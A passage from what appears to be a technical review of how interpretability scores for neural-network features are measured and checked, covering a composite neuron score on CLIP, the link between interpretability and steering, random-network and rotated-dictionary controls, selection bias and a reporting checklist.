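$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Jd}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad C = 1 - e^{-c}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(r_1) + \sigma(r_2)\big], \qquad \sigma(r) = \min(r, 1/r)$$

- **Selectivity, $S$,** measures how well the neuron's activation separates images of its concept from other images. The difference between the two average activations, in standard deviations, is $d$. $J$ is a correction for small samples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A neuron that doesn't separate the images at all scores 0.5.
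- **Causal impact, $C$,** depends on $c$, the average relative change in the network's output when researchers set the neuron to zero and when they double it.
- **Robustness, $R$,** compares activations on altered and clean images. The ratios $r_1$ and $r_2$ are for mild distortions and for changes designed to mislead the network.
- **Human consistency, $H$,** is the share of answers in which people named the concept when they saw images that strongly activate the neuron. Some of these were artificial images generated to activate it as much as possible.

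$H$ differs from label agreement as the maze annotators would measure it. For $H$, participants named the main content of one picture at a time and didn't have to work out what a neuron's pictures had in common. InterpScore also doesn't measure stability across training runs. Bocini repeated the measurements with another seed and got similar scores, but on the same trained network.

#### Ten neurons from CLIP

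Bocini tested InterpScore, a composite score, on ten of the 2,560 neurons in one layer of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The neurons responded to concepts such as fire, sailboats and Donald Trump, and 110 people took part. InterpScore ranged from 0.36 for the puppy neuron to 0.62 for the fire neuron, while selectivity was at least 0.999 for all ten. Bocini concludes that InterpScore reveals differences that selectivity misses. But the ten neurons were chosen for their high selectivity, so that score could barely vary and nearly any other measure would have shown more variation.

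Human consistency influenced InterpScore far more than causal impact did, even though all the parts were weighted equally. Human consistency ranged from 0.20 to 0.87, but causal impact only from 0.08 to 0.31. In the published table, human consistency accounts for 77% of the variance in InterpScore and causal impact for less than 1%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how easily people recognised the pictures. Neurons with different strengths can also get the same score. The Trump and sailboat neurons both score 0.533, although the Trump neuron has twice the causal impact and the sailboat neuron has much higher human consistency (0.83 compared with 0.61).

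Bocini tested whether the other parts predict human consistency by comparing the average of $S$, $C$ and $R$ with $H$. The thesis reports a rank correlation of 0.33, which is not significant with ten neurons ($p = 0.35$) and would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Recalculating it from the published table gives 0.09. The thesis also reports a trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but recalculating that from the table gives 0.02. The data are therefore not good evidence for either relation. Even if the correlations were accurate, they would describe only these ten hand-picked neurons, not the whole layer.

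Bocini recommends reporting the four parts next to the composite, which would at least let readers see why two neurons have the same score. Another option is the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any part is low. It would give "blue walls" a score of 0.06 instead of 0.67. However, it would give "door ahead" zero because the feature had no match in four runs, which could easily happen to a feature that reappears in half of all runs. Setting a minimum for each score that matters to the intended use avoids both problems. For example, a feature meant to control the agent needs to affect its actions, but it may not need to reappear in other agents.

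### Whether good scores go together

Averaging the scores would do less harm if features that scored well on one measure usually scored well on the others. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this in language models, where stable features were easier to describe and affected the output more. But when Jedryszek and Crook compared concepts of the same type in the protein model Boltz-1, a feature's stability had little relation to how well it captured its concept.

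Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether interpretability predicts usefulness for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what a language model writes. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. The interpretability score was a version of the detection score. For steering, another judge gave the text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so fluent text that ignored the concept scored zero.

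They compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs has the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair has the opposite order, and 0 if the two cases are equally common. Tau was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so about 65% of pairs had the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

Differences in sparsity may explain part of this relation. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar sparsity, the average tau fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero. Tau was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features and −0.22 for those with about 520.

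Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. On one model, Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33. The percentage gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (tau = −0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the features that steer best.

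This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a larger gain doesn't mean a higher final score. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 100%, and one that improves from 0.3 to 0.4 gains 33%, but the second steers better. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could exaggerate the gains. The study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the features with the clearest labels in a single SAE are also the best for steering.

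### Null controls for all three scores

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems, and that correcting for multiple tests solves only the easy cases. In harder cases, a result is well above chance but no better than the same analysis would give for a network with random weights.

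#### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for small models.

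As a second control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, and the scores fell to near chance. The high scores for random networks therefore seem to depend on patterns in the text that survive random processing. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, whereas features of trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that an average description score can't show whether SAEs find something that training has added.

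Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. Its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that seed stability collapsed on a random network. Researchers therefore need to run the random-network control for each score they use.

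In the maze, an untrained agent could easily have a feature for keys, because a key is a yellow shape in the picture. That feature could also correlate with the untrained agent's own action probabilities, since the network computes those probabilities from the same activations as the feature. A correlation of 0.55 in the trained agent is therefore more informative when compared with the strongest correlations in untrained agents. Researchers can also correlate the untrained agent's features with the trained agent's moves to see how much of the relation they could find from the picture alone.

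#### Random and rotated dictionaries

Another kind of control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. In one version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) required each decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on description accuracy (0.87 versus 0.90) and on how well a single feature could identify a concept (0.69 versus 0.72). They also did as well at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 versus 0.72).

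These directions were not fully random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a vector's squared length free to change. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder vectors completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%. Good scores therefore don't require precisely learned directions, but the experiments don't show that learning is unnecessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cites a more demanding test, in which researchers used features to control how a model works out which person a sentence refers to. Trained dictionaries clearly did better than a frozen one on this test.

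Comparison with a random dictionary can change the interpretation of a result even when the result holds up. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE features to detect the effect of fine-tuning (further training on examples) on a language model. The effect was about 16 standard deviations from what differences between seeds would produce, and it was just as large when random directions replaced the trained SAE. The effect of fine-tuning was therefore real, but it wasn't evidence about the learned features. The study tried only one random dictionary, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between random dictionaries.

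A rotated dictionary, like the one Lim and colleagues used, is a stricter control than independent random directions. Each control removes a different relation:

| Control | What it removes | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents | Everything the agents learned | The pictures or the SAE's training can produce the score |
| Rotated dictionary | The fit between the SAE's directions and the network | Other directions with the same angles would do as well |
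| Labels shuffled between features | The link between a feature and its label | Judges accept labels that don't fit |
| Shuffled episodes | The timing that links a feature to actions or to another run | Slow changes or position in the episode can produce the score |

With only five untrained agents as controls, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, because the trained agent would have a one in six chance of scoring highest even if training had no effect on the score. With so few controls, the size of the difference is more useful than a significance test.

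### Choosing features by one score and reporting another

If researchers pick the features with the highest scores, they also pick those that were lucky in that measurement. Their expected score in a new measurement is roughly

$$\text{average} + \text{ICC} \times (\text{first score} - \text{average})$$

where the ICC is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features. In the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, it was 0.18 for detection scores on Pythia when only the draw of examples changed. A feature that scored 0.20 above average on one draw would be expected to score only about 0.04 above average on the next.

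Reporting a different score doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose researchers select maze features for their correlation with "right" and then ask annotators to name them from the same episodes. If keys happened to lie on the right in most of those episodes, this could both raise the correlation and make "key on the right" look like a good label. Scoring the features on new episodes would correct both errors. If the two scores come from independent data, the second is a fair measurement of the selected features, but it still doesn't describe the whole dictionary.

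Selection can even create a relation between two unrelated scores. Suppose a dictionary has 200 stable features and 200 unstable ones, and half of each group is related to actions. Researchers discard the 100 features that are neither stable nor related to actions. Half of the stable features are still related to actions, but so are all of the remaining unstable ones. Stability now seems to make a feature less likely to be related to actions, although the two properties were independent in the full dictionary.

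*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) separates the search for features from their evaluation. AI agents search 131,072 features of a language model for the one that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The benchmark then scores the submitted feature on texts reserved for evaluation, including difficult cases such as English texts about Portuguese. In the maze, researchers could name features using one third of the episodes, choose among them using another third and report scores from the rest. If they choose features because they recur in the first five runs, they need new runs to estimate how often those features reappear.

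### What a report should state

For scores from language-model judges, van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum list: the text collection, the way researchers sampled examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of how stable the scores are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. A study that uses all three scores should state:

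- **Selection:** how many features the researchers started with, how they chose the ones they report, and whether the reported scores come from new data.
- **Stability:** whether they retrained the agent, the SAE or both, the number of seeds, the matching rule and threshold, and how many features were too rare to compare.
- **Actions:** the exact measure, how often each feature is active, how many feature-action pairs they tested, how they handled dependence between neighbouring states, and the effect of any ablation.
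- **Labels:** who the annotators or judges were, what they saw and did, their agreement before any discussion, and how well the labels match the activations on a sample that isn't limited to the strongest examples.
- **Null controls:** the result of each control next to the score it checks.
- **Separate scores:** every score for every reported feature, even if the study also gives a composite.
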